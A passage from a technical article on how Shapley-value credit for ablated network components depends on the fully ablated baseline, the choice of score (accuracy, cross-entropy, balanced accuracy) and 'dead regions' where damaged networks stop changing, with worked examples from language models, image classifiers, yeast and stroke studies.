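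In the empty coalition, all three signals come from the prompt about Italy, so the head produces exactly its ordinary output on that prompt. The score is linear in the head's output, so the gap equals the score of the difference between the head's ordinary outputs on the two prompts. Saurez and colleagues use this quantity as the head's importance before they introduce Shapley values. It has a clear meaning, and it is sensible to want to divide it among the three signals.

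The division fits what earlier research found about particular heads. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, queries account for most of the importance of the heads that copy the name into the output, and keys account for most of the importance of the heads that route information to them.

A contrasting prompt can make the total meaningful, but it changes what the credits measure. A signal that is the same for France and Italy gets zero credit because swapping it changes nothing. This includes any signal that the question is about a capital city, even if the head would be useless without it. A contrast between the capital of France and the currency of France could give credit to that signal and remove it from the ones that identify the country. Efficiency holds for both contrasts, but the credits sum to a different gap in each.

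The two prompts are also interchangeable. If Italy becomes the original prompt and France the reference, with the score unchanged, every order of restoring the signals runs in reverse, so each credit keeps its size and changes sign. Either prompt can therefore serve as the empty one, and the credits explain the difference between two working states of the head but not how the head comes to work.

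The other six coalitions are still mixtures, such as a query from the French prompt with keys from the Italian one. No real prompt produces such a mixture unless some of the signals happen to coincide. The total depends only on the two ordinary states, but how it is divided among the three signals depends on the six mixtures.

### Parts of the system that are not on the list

A fully ablated network can also behave in an understandable way because the experimenter listed only some of its parts. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how language models do addition when every example answer in the prompt is one too large. The models pick up the pattern and add one as well. With a particular group of attention heads ablated, the model gave the off-by-one answer 0% of the time and the ordinary sum 100%. The result was the same whether the ablation used zeros, averages or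 activations matched to each problem.

If those heads are the listed components, the network still adds correctly in the empty coalition. When V is the percentage of off-by-one answers, V(∅) is 0%, and the gap measures the extra step of adding one. It doesn't measure addition itself, because the parts that add are running in every coalition. This is probably the most useful kind of empty state, because the remaining network performs a known task and the listed heads account for a known departure from it.

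*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests circuits of neurons in the later layers of a language model by ablating the later-layer neurons outside the circuit. All attention heads and earlier layers keep running, but the zero point for faithfulness comes from a model in which every attention head and every neuron is ablated. The faithfulness of a circuit with no neurons could therefore be well above zero, because the heads and earlier layers would still contribute to the score. To divide credit among the later neurons, V(∅) should be the score with only those neurons ablated.

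In biology, a great deal usually remains after every listed component is ablated. The yeast experiments that Kaufman and colleagues analyse involve five genes, and the score is how well the cells survive ultraviolet light compared with normal yeast. A strain lacking all five keeps the rest of its genome. The five belong to one of three major DNA repair systems, and another of the three specialises in damage from ultraviolet light, so some cells might survive without the five genes. If survival were 5% of normal, the credits should sum to 0.95, and the game-theory convention that an empty coalition is worth nothing would be slightly wrong.

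The convention looks safer for their worms. The list includes eight of the 16 pairs of sensory neurons in the worm's chemical sensing system, so a worm without them can still crawl and may still sense something. But the score is the difference between arrivals at two spots, and a worm that wanders at random should reach both equally often and score about zero.

Simulated brains show the remainder in a purer form. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, measure how much each region of a model brain influences every other region. They take one of 219 regions as the target and lesion combinations of the others by setting their connections to zero, which came to about 480 million simulated lesions for their simplest model. In that model, the activity x of a target region i follows

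$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-x_i+g\sum_j W_{ij}x_j+\sigma\xi,$$

where τ sets the speed of change, W holds the connection strengths, g scales them and σξ is random noise. Lesioning every other region removes the sum in the middle. The target region still responds to its own noise, with activity that decays and starts up again. In the most detailed of their three models, each region is an oscillator that keeps its own rhythm in isolation.

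V(∅) is therefore the activity of an isolated region. At each moment, the credits of the other regions sum to the target's normal activity minus its isolated activity. This seems right, because the other regions shouldn't get credit for activity that the target produces by itself. Fakhar and colleagues also expect influences from regions missing from the data to end up in a separate leftover term, much like an intercept.

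Studies of stroke patients instead treat the remainder as a component. Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues (2020), in *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, divide credit for attention among 11 bundles of nerve fibres and a twelfth player called the "rest of the brain", which covers the white matter outside those bundles. They included it because a large credit for the rest of the brain would suggest that the list is missing an important bundle. It was among the strongest positive contributors in a test that involves crossing out letters on a page.

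Without this player, the empty coalition is a brain that has lost 11 bundles and still works in other ways. Adding the player fixes this but creates another difficulty, because the empty coalition becomes a brain that has lost all of this white matter, and no patient who could take the test is in that condition.

### Empty states that nobody observed

When experimenters can't produce a coalition, they have to estimate its score with a statistical model, as in the worm study. Kaufman and colleagues had measurements for 21 of the 32 possible yeast strains. On held-out measurements, their model explained 79.6% of the variation for yeast and between 65% and 80% for worms, depending on the attractant.

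One argument is that the credits are more reliable than the individual predictions, because each credit averages many predictions and unbiased errors tend to cancel. This is a good reason to trust the differences between components' credits. It doesn't make their total more reliable, because if V(∅) is itself a prediction, its whole error goes into that total.

V(∅) is also likely to be one of the hardest scores to predict. Kaufman and colleagues mention that biologists can usually damage only a few elements at a time, and the empty coalition requires damage to all of them. For yeast, they condense the scores into a short formula in which every term requires the gene RAD18, so any strain without RAD18 has a predicted survival of zero. The predicted zero for the empty coalition therefore comes from a pattern across many strains, and an experiment on the fully depleted strain could still contradict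 it.

The stroke data are further from the empty state. The 2020 study had 25 patients, and none had lost more than 88% of any one bundle. Its predictive model still had to estimate scores for brains in which any combination of the 12 players was completely destroyed. When Toba and colleagues tested the model on patients it hadn't seen, it classified 91% correctly on one attention test, 75% on another and 68% on the letter test, where chance was about 50%. These figures measure the model's accuracy only for partial damage, because there were no patients with total damage to test it on.

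A larger sample helps less than one might expect. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, studied 272 patients, 30 of whom had weakness in the left limbs. They began with 151 players, which were 150 regions and the rest of the brain. They repeatedly merged the regions with the least credit into the rest of the brain, until three nerve tracts remained with significant credit. Merging players changes neither the intact brain nor the fully damaged one, so in principle the original 151 players and the final four divide the same total. In practice, they refit the predictive model as the list shrinks, which can change the predicted V(∅).

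Their predictive model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and cannot extrapolate a trend beyond its data. For total damage, it bases its prediction on patients whose injuries fall on the same side of each tree's cut-offs, even if those injuries are far smaller. The model was right for 95% of patients in testing, against 80% by chance, but Toba and colleagues warn that dependencies in the data can bias such models. The score here is 1 for normal movement and 0 for a deficit, so if the forest predicts normal movement for an undamaged brain and a deficit for a destroyed one, the credits sum to 1. That total would have been the same for almost any list of regions, so the study's findings about movement are all in how the total is divided among the tracts.

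## How the choice of score sets the size of the gap

The total of 1 in the stroke study follows from how the researchers scored movement. The gap for an artificial network also depends on what the experimenter measures, and can be large, small or negative even when the replacement values are fixed.

### Points for a constant answer

If a fully ablated classifier gives the same answer to every input, its accuracy is the proportion of test inputs in that class. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that accuracy depends on the test set as well as the model. They give the example of a classifier that is right on 89% of a test set with 800 cases of one class, 150 of a second and 50 of a third. If full ablation left this classifier with a constant answer, that answer would be equally uninformative about the cases whichever class it was. But the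 ablated accuracy would be 80%, 15% or 5% depending on the class, and the gap from 89% would be 9, 74 or 84 percentage points.

A constant answer can score higher than the intact network. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers that check language models' responses for safety violations. Only 8.3% of the responses in the test set are violations, so a classifier that never reported one would be 91.7% accurate. The two classifiers catch 76% and 57% of the violations, but their accuracies are only about 85% and 90%. If full ablation made each classifier always answer "no violation", the components' credits would sum to about −7 percentage points for the first classifier and −2 for the second.

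Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. With two classes, a constant answer is right on all of one class and none of the other, so it scores 50% whichever class is chosen. The two classifiers score 81% and 75%, so their gaps become 31 and 25 points. A related score, Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0 for any constant answer and 1 for a perfect classifier. Because J is a linear rescaling of balanced accuracy, each component has the same share of the gap under both scores.

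Some scores can be undefined when a network gives the same answer to every input. Precision, for example, is the proportion of a classifier's positive reports that are correct, so it is 0/0 for a classifier that never reports a positive. V(∅), and therefore the total that the credits must add up to, then depends on the value that the experimenter's software uses in place of 0/0.

### The gender classifier in Neuron Shapley

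The test set for Ghorbani and Zou's gender classifier is split about 40 to 60 between the two classes, so the credits sum to 38 points if the fully ablated network always predicts the larger class and 58 if it always predicts the smaller one. The network ignores the photograph in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes only from which class it predicts.

As Ghorbani and Zou removed filters, accuracy dropped sharply from 60% to 40%, which they attribute to the class imbalance. The network presumably switched from always naming the larger class to always naming the smaller one. If restoring a filter reverses this switch, the filter earns 20 percentage points for that removal order, even though the network gets no better at telling the classes apart. Their algorithm stops measuring once accuracy falls below 60%, so it counts the switch only if the larger class makes up at least 60% of the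 images in use.

The table compares several scores for this network, assuming it is right on 98% of each class. F1 combines precision with the proportion of positives the classifier finds. Here, the larger class counts as positive. The last row uses a second test set, in which four groups defined by gender and race are equally common. The network's average accuracy on that set was 84.9%.

| Score | Intact | Always the larger class | Always the smaller class | Gap |
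|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 98 | 60 | 40 | 38 or 58 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 98 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Youden's J (×100) | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| F1 (×100) | 98 | 75 | 0 | 23 or 98 |
| Accuracy on the second test set (%) | 84.9 | 50 | 50 | 34.9 |

The problem is worst when an experimenter wants credits for a single group. Every photograph of a black woman has the same correct answer, so a network that always gives the same answer is right on all of them or none. The intact network was right on 54.7% of the black women in the second test set, so the credits for that group would sum to either −45.3 or 54.7 points.

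### Cross-entropy and confident errors

Many experiments score a network by the probability it gives each answer. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer, averaged over the test set. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A lower loss is better, so V is minus the loss.

A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1000, or about 6.91 nats. Another broken network might put almost all its probability on one class and assign every other class a probability of one in a million. If the classes are equally common, its loss is about 13.8 nats. Neither network's output depends on the image, and both are right about one time in a thousand, so their gaps are the same in accuracy, but the second network's gap is almost 7 nats larger in cross-entropy.

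The extra amount has an exact meaning. If a fraction $\pi_k$ of the test images belongs to class k, and the network always gives that class the probability $q_k$, the loss is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k\ln q_k=-\sum_k \pi_k\ln \pi_k+\sum_k \pi_k\ln\frac{\pi_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term on the right is the loss of the best possible constant output, which gives each class its true frequency. The second is a penalty for any other constant output. If the intact network has a loss of 1 nat, the gap for the confident broken network is 12.8 nats, of which the penalty accounts for 6.9. A component can then receive credit just for making the broken network less confident in its wrong answer.

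This penalty has no upper limit, and in language models it can make up most of the gap. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 language models for small groups of neurons whose removal is catastrophic. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss per token (a word or part of a word). Setting three neurons in Gemma-7B to zero raised its perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, so the loss rose from 2.3 to 50.2 nats. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5 nats. If those three neurons are the listed components, about 38 of the 48 nats in the gap come from the damaged model doing worse than an even guess.

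Accuracy can hide differences in damage that cross-entropy shows. Qin and colleagues removed a few neurons from each of three models of about 70 billion parameters, and all three then scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Their cross-entropy losses, however, were about 15 nats for one model and 10 for the other two. A score of zero can also be below chance. GPQA-Diamond's science questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. The intact Llama-3.3-70B scored 28.8%, and the damaged model scored 0, probably because it no longer gave answers the grader could read. Most of that 28.8-point gap therefore measures the ability to give a readable answer, and only about 4 points are an improvement on guessing.

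A very large gap can also make a poor result look good. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with a reconstruction built from a small number of features. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on "loss recovered", a measure defined in *SAEBench* (2025) that works like faithfulness with zero ablation as its zero point. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Gao and colleagues explain that zeroing the layer causes such a high loss that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

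A bounded score limits the size of the gap. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of circuits, reports the difference between the probabilities of two answers alongside the difference between their logits. The difference in probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a language model as components and uses 1 divided by perplexity as the score. This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, so it lies between 0 and 1.

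Sun and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that a model with no layers scores 0. This is nearly harmless when the score is the reciprocal of perplexity. The intact LLaMA-7B, with a perplexity of 5.68, scores 0.176, while guessing evenly among its 32,000 tokens would score 0.00003. They make the same assumption for accuracy, where it is riskier because a model with no layers could still score at chance on a multiple-choice test.

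### How a change of scale alters the shares

Adding a constant to a score leaves the credits unchanged, and multiplying the score by a positive number multiplies every credit by that number. Neither affects a component's share of the gap. A nonlinear change to the score can affect the shares even if it ranks the coalitions in the same order.

Taking the logarithm of each accuracy of the three-component classifier shows this. The credit of A becomes

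$$\phi_A=\tfrac16\ln\tfrac{50}{10}+\tfrac16\ln\tfrac{30}{10}+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac{90}{10}=1.184,$$

and the gap becomes ln 90 − ln 10 = 2.197.

| Score | A | B | C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.67 (46%) | 26.67 (33%) | 16.67 (21%) | 80 |
| Logarithm of accuracy | 1.184 (54%) | 0.634 (29%) | 0.379 (17%) | 2.197 |

A gains because logarithms measure ratios, so the first rise above chance counts for more. In the order B, A, C, restoring A raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, and restoring C raises it from 50% to 90%. Both steps add 40 percentage points, but the first multiplies accuracy by 5 and the second by 1.8. Using logarithms therefore raises A's share of the gap from 50% to 73% in that order, and from 25% to 50% in the order C, A, B.

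The same thing happens in a real language model. Qin and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B after ablating every combination of four neurons, which is enough to calculate those neurons' exact Shapley values. The table gives each neuron's share of the gap on three scales.

| Score | Neuron 0 (%) | Neuron 1 (%) | Neuron 2 (%) | Neuron 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
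| Logarithm of perplexity | 23.7 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| 1 ÷ perplexity | 16.8 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 25.4 |

The intact model's perplexity is 13.5. Perplexity stays below 31 as long as any of the four neurons is intact, and jumps to 386,563 when all four are ablated. On the first scale, this jump makes up nearly the whole gap, and restoring any one neuron reverses it, so the four split the credit equally. On the last scale, more than half of the gap lies between perplexities of 13.5 and 30.2. The neurons differ in this range. Perplexity is 30.2 when only neuron 0 is intact and 15.4 when only neuron 1 is.

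Both answers are correct. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes different value functions as "each answering another question". Here, the first scale measures which neurons can prevent a collapse, and the last is more sensitive to which neurons keep predictions good.

A change of scale can also turn a positive credit negative. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asks language models to choose between two flights and divides credit for the answer among the words of the prompt. For one model, the prices and travel times typically received 19.1% of the credit when the score was the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), 16.4% when it was the probability p, and 24.2% when it was ln p, all calculated from the same outputs. Switching from log-odds to probability changed the sign of 89 of the 784 credits. A word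 can raise the score in some coalitions and lower it in others, and the scale affects which effect is larger on average. The calculation would be the same if the players were components instead of words.

One might choose a scale on which the parts' effects add up. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) studies a model whose log-odds are a sum of separate effects, one for each input feature. On the log-odds scale, a feature's credit doesn't depend on the values of the other features, but on the probability scale it does. This is a good reason to use log-odds for such a model. In a network, later components work on the output of earlier ones, so there may be no scale on which their effects add up.

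A better general reason to prefer scores such as accuracy and cross-entropy is that they are averages over test inputs, so experimenters can average the credits too. The logarithm of accuracy isn't such an average, and it is undefined for an image that the network gets wrong, because the accuracy is 0. The reciprocal of perplexity is defined for single tokens, but its value for a whole text is not the average of its values for the tokens. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows how much the order of averaging and converting can matter. Two equally likely log-odds of 0 and 4 average to 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

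### Scores that are zero for the empty coalition by definition

Another way to deal with V(∅) is to choose a score that doesn't require running an ablated network. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, records where each attention head directs most of its attention in 500 mathematics problems. The score of a coalition is the joint entropy of its members' records, which measures how varied they are together. An empty set of heads has no records and therefore zero entropy, so the Shapley credits sum to the joint entropy of all the heads.

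However, entropy doesn't measure performance. A head that attends to words at random can have higher entropy than one that reliably finds the right word. Bouchaffra still has to test the scores by removing heads and measuring perplexity. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When at most 12% of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes gave lower perplexity.

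The total also depends on the test data. The entropy of 500 records can't exceed ln 500, or 6.215 nats. In the first layer of BERT, another language model, nearly every pair of heads shares 6.215 nats of information, which is possible only if each head's record is different for every problem. The joint entropy of the layer is then also 6.215 nats, and each head's Shapley value is an equal share of it. With 1,000 problems, the total could rise to 6.908 nats without any change in the heads.

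Bouchaffra's importance scores, however, are not Shapley values of joint entropy, because they add half of the information that each pair of heads shares instead of subtracting it. If two identical heads each have an entropy of 6.215 nats, their joint entropy is also 6.215 nats, so each head's Shapley value is 3.11. Bouchaffra's formula gives each head 9.32, for a total of 18.6. The removal experiment therefore does not test the Shapley values.

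A score can also be so simple that computing Shapley values gives no new information. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) divides credit among pieces of a model's input. In one version, a coalition's score is the total attention its members receive, and the empty coalition scores 0. A piece adds its own attention weight to any coalition it joins, so that weight is its Shapley value.

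When the players are complete systems, a measure of performance can be zero for the empty coalition without any special definition. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) divides credit among 18 models for solving 880 programming problems. A coalition gets credit for a problem if at least one member solves it, and the models that solve it share that credit equally. The empty coalition solves no problems, so its score is zero. Each model can attempt a problem by itself, so any coalition's score can be computed from the 18 models' separate results. Attention heads can't attempt problems by themselves because they work only as parts of a network.

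## How much of the network can be ablated before credit stops changing

A network usually fails long before it has lost all its filters or attention heads, because these components work only as parts of a network. If ablating any number of further components then leaves its score unchanged, the empty coalition is just one of many broken networks with that score, and V(∅) needs no separate interpretation. Experiments can test whether the score stays the same.

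### Removing components until the network fails

Ghorbani and Zou tested this in 2020 by removing filters one by one in random order and recording the accuracy as they went. They used 100 random orders for each of two networks. Inception-v3 failed after losing about 10% of its 17,216 filters, and SqueezeNet after losing about 20% of its 2,976. They write that for any coalition that is not large enough, "the performance is completely degraded".

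The dead region is the range of coalitions so depleted that restoring a component doesn't change the score. For Inception-v3, it covers roughly nine-tenths of all coalition sizes. About nine-tenths of the weight in a filter's credit therefore falls on comparisons between two broken networks, and these comparisons add nothing to the credit. The whole gap of about 74 points between the full and fully ablated networks comes from the last 1,700 or so filters restored in each ordering.

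The score also changes little when only a few random components are missing, such as 20 of Inception-v3's filters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B changed scores on seven of eight benchmarks by less than 3%. The score on school mathematics problems fell by 6%, but that drop varied by almost as much between runs. Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in models of about 70 billion parameters and saw perplexity rise gradually. One of those models has over 1.1 billion neurons, so 1,000 is only about a millionth of the number missing in the empty coalition.

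How much of a network can be ablated also depends on which components are removed. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then removed neurons in order of their estimated Shapley values. Some of the networks were trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced the regularised networks to chance, while the unregularised ones still scored 50%. Removing the other 160 instead did not harm the regularised networks and only slightly harmed the unregularised ones.

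A regularised network can therefore be dead with 160 neurons intact and work normally with only the 40 important ones. Random removal takes out important neurons at the same rate as the rest, so about 20 of the 40 remain when half the network is gone. The size of the dead region then depends on how many of those 40 the network needs, which removal by rank doesn't measure.

Dixit and colleagues found a similar contrast in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, which are separate blocks of neurons, and the model uses two of them for each token. The researchers ranked the 256 experts by their contributions to arithmetic and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. With the top 40 experts removed, the model solved none, while removing the bottom 70 lowered its accuracy by 14%, about the same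 loss as from removing a single high-ranking expert. Removing only the lowest-ranked expert slightly raised accuracy.

### The random-ablation curve

Instead of fixing the number of missing components, we can keep each component intact with probability p, independently of the others. The average score is then a function of p, the random-ablation curve:

$$f(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}\,V(S).$$

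Every component is ablated at p = 0 and intact at p = 1, so f(0) = V(∅) and f(1) = V(N). The total rise of the curve is therefore V(N) − V(∅).

The all-or-nothing parts of the three-component classifier's accuracy give its curve directly. The 10 constant points are always there, the 60 that need a particular pair of components are there with probability p², and the 20 that need all three are there with probability p³:

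$$f(p)=10+60p^2+20p^3.$$

The slope of the curve comes from a function that Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced to help compute the values of large games. It gives each component i its own probability $x_i$ of being intact. Let F be the average score under these probabilities. We can split F according to whether component i is intact:

$$F=x_i\,F_{i\text{ intact}}+(1-x_i)\,F_{i\text{ ablated}}.$$

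Neither average on the right depends on $x_i$, so raising $x_i$ changes F at the rate $F_{i\text{ intact}}-F_{i\text{ ablated}}$. This difference is the average marginal contribution of component i. When all the other components have probability p, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write it as

$$m_i(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big].$$

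Raising p raises all the $x_i$ together, so the slope of the random-ablation curve is the sum of these contributions. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 recovers the gap:

$$f'(p)=\sum_i m_i(p),\qquad \int_0^1\sum_i m_i(p)\,dp=f(1)-f(0)=V(N)-V(\emptyset).$$

Owen also proved that integrating $m_i(p)$ alone gives the Shapley value of component i. To see why, suppose each component returns to the network at a random time between 0 and 1, so all orders of return are equally likely. If component i returns at time p, each of the others is already there with probability p, so its expected marginal contribution is $m_i(p)$. Averaging over all return times gives the integral. *DU-Shapley* (2023) similarly describes the result as a player's expected contribution to a random set.

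The derivation above is a second proof of efficiency. Probability theorists already knew the slope formula as the Margulis–Russo formula, but for scores that are always 0 or 1 and never fall when a component is restored. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) proves that version by differentiating the sum directly. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) points out that the formula and Owen's theorem together give "a quick verification of the efficiency property". The derivation above works without either restriction on the score because it keeps the signs of the marginal contributions.

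For the classifier, the average marginal contributions are 60p + 20p² for A, 40p + 20p² for B and 20p + 20p² for C. Integrating them over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley credits of 36.67, 26.67 and 16.67.

| p | f(p) | A | B | C | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14.06 | 16.25 | 11.25 | 6.25 | 33.75 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 52.19 | 56.25 | 41.25 | 26.25 | 123.75 |
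| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 180 |

The last row contains the leave-one-out effects. Their sum, 180, is the slope of the curve at the intact end, whereas the gap of 80 is the curve's total rise. The row for p = 0.5 contains the Banzhaf values, an alternative to Shapley credits that weights every coalition equally.

### What a flat dead region does to the total

Suppose that every coalition of k or fewer components has the same score c. The empty coalition is one of them, so V(∅) = c. In every order, the first k components to return add nothing, and the remaining contributions telescope to

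$$V(N)-V(S_k)=V(N)-c,$$

where $S_k$ is the coalition after k components have returned. The total is therefore the difference between the intact network and any dead one. For Inception-v3, an experimenter could measure it with a network that still has 80% of its filters and never run the empty network.

This resolves much of the worry about the fully ablated network. That network is still unintelligible, but the total credit no longer depends on anything peculiar to it. The credits divide the difference between a working network and a failed one, which is a reasonable quantity to divide.

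Engineers have long divided credit in this way among the parts of machines. They use the same curve, called the reliability function, for the probability that a machine works when each part works with probability p. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) relates this function to an index of importance that Barlow and Proschan introduced in 1975. A part's index is the probability that its failure is the one that stops the machine. If the parts have independent lifetimes with the same distribution, this equals the part's Shapley value. The probabilities sum to 1 because one of the parts must be the one whose failure stops the machine. As long as a stopped machine doesn't start again when more parts fail, there is no need to check what it does when every part has failed.

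The choice of score can help make a dead region flat. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so on the full set any constant answer is right 0.1% of the time. As Inception-v3 loses more filters, it could switch from one constant answer to another without changing its accuracy. On the mathematics problems that Dixit and colleagues used, a model that writes gibberish is unlikely to solve a problem by accident, so once accuracy reaches zero, it probably stays there.

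Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, saw a score level off in two models that describe images. They masked neurons in order of importance until the models produced only repeated characters, unrelated words or nothing. For pictures of cars, this took five neurons in one model and about 1,200 in the other, and masking more changed little. But 1,200 is well under 1% of the roughly 350,000 neurons in the part of the model they masked, so the experiment shows that the score is stable just after the collapse but doesn't test most of the range between there and the empty coalition. Masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect, which matters because the Shapley value averages over random orders.

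### Dead regions that are not flat

A network can also fail and then go on changing, as SqueezeNet does when its accuracy drops from 60% to 40%.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a dip followed by a recovery. They removed random neurons from GPT-2 and tested whether it preferred the right one of two names to complete each of 300 sentences. They used a single random seed, so the exact figures could change with another seed. In the table, a positive logit difference means the model prefers the right name, and perplexity was measured on a separate set of short stories.

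| Neurons removed (%) | Logit difference | Accuracy on names (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 94.8 | 11.5 |
| 30 | −0.90 | 35.6 | 102 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 38.2 | 300 |
| 70 | −0.04 | 47.9 | 1,126 |

With 30% of its neurons ablated, the model tends to choose the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the attention heads still copy a name into the output, but damaged signals direct them to the wrong one. With more neurons ablated, the misleading signal fades too, and the model favors neither name by much.

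In the table, the logit difference falls from −0.04 to −0.90 as the share of neurons removed drops from 70% to 30%, so the average marginal contributions of the neurons restored in this range sum to a negative number. The total credit therefore depends on the choice of reference network. Measured from the model with 30% of its neurons removed, it would be 3.84. If the model with no neurons scores about the same as the one with 70% removed, the true gap between the full model and the fully ablated one is only about 2.98.

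Perplexity, by contrast, rises in the same experiment with no sign of levelling off. Its logarithm, the cross-entropy loss, goes from 2.4 nats to 4.6, 5.7 and 7.0. The same network can therefore have a flat region for one score and none for another. Experimenters who rely on flatness have to check it for the score they are dividing among components, down to the fully ablated network.

When the list of components is short, the dead region may contain only the empty coalition. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, as they did in the larger model whose credits appear above. The smaller model has a perplexity of 17.9 when intact, at most 24.9 when at least one of the four neurons remains, and about 1.6 million when all four are masked. The gap between the intact and fully masked models is 11.4 nats of cross-entropy, and restoring the first neuron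 closes 98% of it on average. The total credit here depends almost entirely on how badly the empty coalition performs, so no other coalition can replace it as the baseline.

### Credit that comes only from nearly intact networks

Even a perfectly flat dead region narrows what the Shapley value measures. If restoring a filter changes the output only in coalitions with more than 90% of the filters, all of the credit comes from those coalitions. The formula nominally covers networks of every size, but in practice it averages a filter's effect over lightly damaged networks.

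This limits the credit any filter can receive. For p below 0.9, a filter's average marginal contribution is about zero. Above 0.9, it can't exceed the gap of 74 points, unless some damaged network outperforms the intact one. The integral is therefore at most 0.1 × 74 = 7.4 points, or a tenth of the total. A filter the network can't work without would have a leave-one-out effect of 74 points but a credit of only 7.4. If the same network still worked with half its filters removed, that filter's credit could reach 37. A component's credit thus depends on how robust the rest of the network is, as well as on what the component does.

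The dead region also weakens one of the main reasons for using the Shapley value, which is to give credit to components that can replace each other. Take an idealised network that scores 74% when more than 90% of its filters are intact and at least one of two duplicate filters is among them. Otherwise it scores zero. One duplicate matters only when the other is missing, which has probability 1 − p. Its credit is

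$$\int_{0.9}^{1}74\,(1-p)\,dp=0.37.$$

An indispensable filter in such a network would receive 7.4 points, 20 times as much as a duplicate. Without the dead region, the two integrals would run from 0 to 1, and the indispensable filter would receive 74 points, only twice the 37 points for each duplicate. The dead region makes a duplicate look nearly as unimportant as it does under leave-one-out.

Most of the 74 points in this example go to ordinary filters, because each has a small chance of being the one that takes the network past the 90% mark. A filter gets this credit for being part of a large enough group, so we can infer little from it about what that filter does individually. The split still seems fair in one sense, since the network needs most of these filters.

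Kalai proved in 2004 that this connection is exact for scores that are always 0 or 1 and never fall when a component is restored. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) describes the theorem for a sequence of such scores with more and more components. The curve rises from almost 0 to almost 1 over an ever shorter range of p if and only if the largest Shapley value shrinks towards zero. If a single component decides the score, the curve is the straight line f(p) = p and that component gets all the credit. If the score depends on a majority vote, the curve gets steeper and each component's share of the credit shrinks as more components vote.

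Inception-v3 probably lies between these cases. Its accuracy can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and removing its 20 most important filters ruins that accuracy. But removing 10% of all filters at random would take out only about two of those 20. The network may therefore depend both on a few important filters and on having enough ordinary ones.

A large dead region also makes some methods of estimating credit inefficient. Liu and colleagues, whose players are a model's input features, estimate Owen's integral from 21 equally spaced values of p when there are 20 or more players. On a curve like Inception-v3's, 18 of those values would fall below 0.9, where there is nothing to measure.

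### Stopping the measurement early

Ghorbani and Zou use the dead region to save time. Their algorithm starts each random order with the intact network and removes one filter at a time. Once the score falls below a threshold, the algorithm treats the network as dead and sets the marginal contributions of all the remaining filters to zero. This step, called truncation, skips more than 90% of the measurements in Inception-v3, because most orders end before the 1,500th removal. This matters because the measurements can be slow. Sampling 1,000 complete orders for Mixtral's 256 experts took Dixit and colleagues just under nine days on one graphics processor.

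Truncation changes the total. If the last network the algorithm measures in an order has the coalition $S_{\text{stop}}$ intact, the contributions in that order telescope to

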